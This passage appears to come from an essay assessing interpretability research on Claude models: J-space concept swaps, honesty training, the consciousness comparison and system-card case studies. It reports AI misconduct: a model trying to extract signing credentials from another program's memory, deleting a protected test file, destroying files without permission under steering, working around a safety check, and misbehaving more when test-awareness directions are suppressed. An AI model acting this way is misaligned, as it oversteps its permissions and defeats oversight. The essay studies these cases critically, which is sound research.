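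This is one of the better results in the field, because the team's account specified the new answer in advance and the method beat reasonable alternatives. Dormant pathways are also less of a concern here than when patching along a direction found by search, because the team computed the directions from unrelated prompts and didn't choose them for their effect on these questions. But in a wider test that applied the same swap to different questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 trials gave the predicted answer, rising to 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words did badly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

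### A workspace and its exceptions

The J-space account also predicts that some tasks don't depend on these directions. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens during both tasks, so seeing a concept there doesn't show that the model is using it.

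Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as "automatic", by analogy with things people do without deliberate thought. But they acknowledge that the categories don't always match human intuition, and suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" in a language model. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space can't be false. The researchers also can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space. The claim would be easier to test if they sorted new tasks into the two groups before running the experiment.

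A training experiment tested a bolder prediction. If models reason using concepts they are ready to express, training a model on what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts it. The team stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to respond with thoughts about honesty and other principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. On a test of whether it would admit that an agent had fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 is the most honest. In role-plays with secret instructions to deceive the user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

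The team then removed the J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection. This raised the first score to 0.22, almost its starting value, but raised the second only to 0.23. The prediction succeeded, and the removal shows that those directions were responsible for much of the improvement. The result is weaker evidence for the workspace account as a whole, because even without that account, one might expect training on paragraphs about honesty to make a model more honest. The experiment compared the trained model with the original, so it doesn't show whether this method works better than training the model directly on honest answers.

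The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of responses from the model with the hidden objective, even when the questions were ordinary. It showed neither word in a normal model, and the logit lens didn't show them in the altered one. The comparison is useful, but the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have had to notice them in long lists of other words.

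### The comparison with consciousness

Gurnee and colleagues connect these results to access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for information available for reasoning, speech and controlling action. They also draw on global workspace theory, the idea that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), the work gave "fresh ammunition" to the debate over machine consciousness.

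The tests support part of the comparison. The lens selects concepts that the model can report, so reportability was built in. Nothing guaranteed, however, that these concepts would matter for silent reasoning. The evidence for a brain-like workspace is weaker. The team did not show that Claude has separate specialised processors. Information in a transformer also moves through the layers in one direction, whereas the theory relies on loops.

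They tested for "ignition", the sudden commitment to one interpretation that the theory associates with consciousness. They blended the vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and gradually changed the mixture. The model's activations also changed gradually in early layers, but from a little over a third of the way through the model they switched sharply from one country to the other. That fits the theory, but any network that has to distinguish between two countries might do the same.

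*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on the research, adds that a conscious system must also be able to report the contents of its workspace to itself. The closest evidence comes from prompts that told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-lens anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The word may be a sign that the model detected its failure, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that the instruction itself could have caused the reaction.

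Their results therefore support calling the J-space a set of concepts available for report and some kinds of reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer for programmers, says it is premature to call this route "conscious". The word adds little to the tested claims unless it leads to further predictions, and most readers will take it to mean more than that the concepts are available.

### What happened when Anthropic turned up an "unsafe" feature

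Developers now use interpretability in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit signed code, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. The model searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. An SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

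Amplifying the feature and suppressing it both reduced the model's search for credentials, although the label suggests that amplification should make the model more reckless and suppression should make it more careful. Suppression reduced the search because the model carried on with the task by ordinary means, while amplification reduced it because the model refused the task as unsafe. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

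Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, so that at low strength it brings the action to mind and at high strength the disapproval outweighs it. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This partly supports the explanation, though the similarities were small, at no more than 0.13. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic proposed it after seeing the results. It could test the idea by removing the part of the feature that overlaps with those emotions. If disapproval causes the refusals, amplifying what remains should produce fewer of them.

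The label may correctly describe when the feature is active without describing what the model does with the information. An engineer who suppressed every feature with an alarming name could remove the signals that make a model stop. Reassuring names can also mislead. In other experiments, directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, while directions for frustration and paranoia did the opposite. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected.

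A prediction about tests held up better. Anthropic had found in earlier models that suppressing directions associated with being tested led to more misbehaviour, and it found the same in an early version of Mythos Preview. The largest increase was in helping people with harmful requests. Suppressing random directions had smaller effects or no significant effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. Suppressing the test-related directions could still have the side effects that Google DeepMind's team warned about, for example if those directions also carry some of the model's caution.

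Anthropic's tools sometimes gave different results. In one session, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. A tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences suggested that the model was thinking about how it would be graded, but no SAE feature did. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suspected that its SAEs were too small to have learned the right feature. That may be correct, but the same explanation could be given for any missing feature. Anthropic also didn't test whether the supposed thoughts about grading affected the model's behavior.

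A simpler method sometimes worked better when Anthropic investigated why training had made some kinds of misconduct more common. Anthropic struggled to trace the change to particular features, but in some cases it found the responsible training data by searching for key phrases.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The earlier Mythos Preview card shows why such statements need careful reading. In one case, features for breaking policy and for secrecy were active while the model worked around a safety check, but the interpretability tool that gives its output in sentences indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around the check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

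### When usefulness is evidence of truth

A method can be useful without explaining anything. Google DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, but it doesn't show how the model recognises them or whether the model uses the direction the probe found. Conversely, an SAE could contain accurate features and still perform worse than a probe trained for the task.

A method's success supports an explanation to the extent that the method would have failed if the explanation were wrong. The swap from spider to ant meets this standard well, because the answer should have stayed at 8 if the model had memorised it. The improvement in Haiku's honesty meets it less well, because several accounts of training predict the same improvement. Outperforming a weak alternative method may not meet it at all.

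The same standard applies to failures. Google DeepMind's negative result counts against the prediction that SAE latents would generalise better than a linear probe, and against using current SAEs for that task. It doesn't refute the broader idea that networks contain features. But successes can support that idea only if some result of this kind could count against it.
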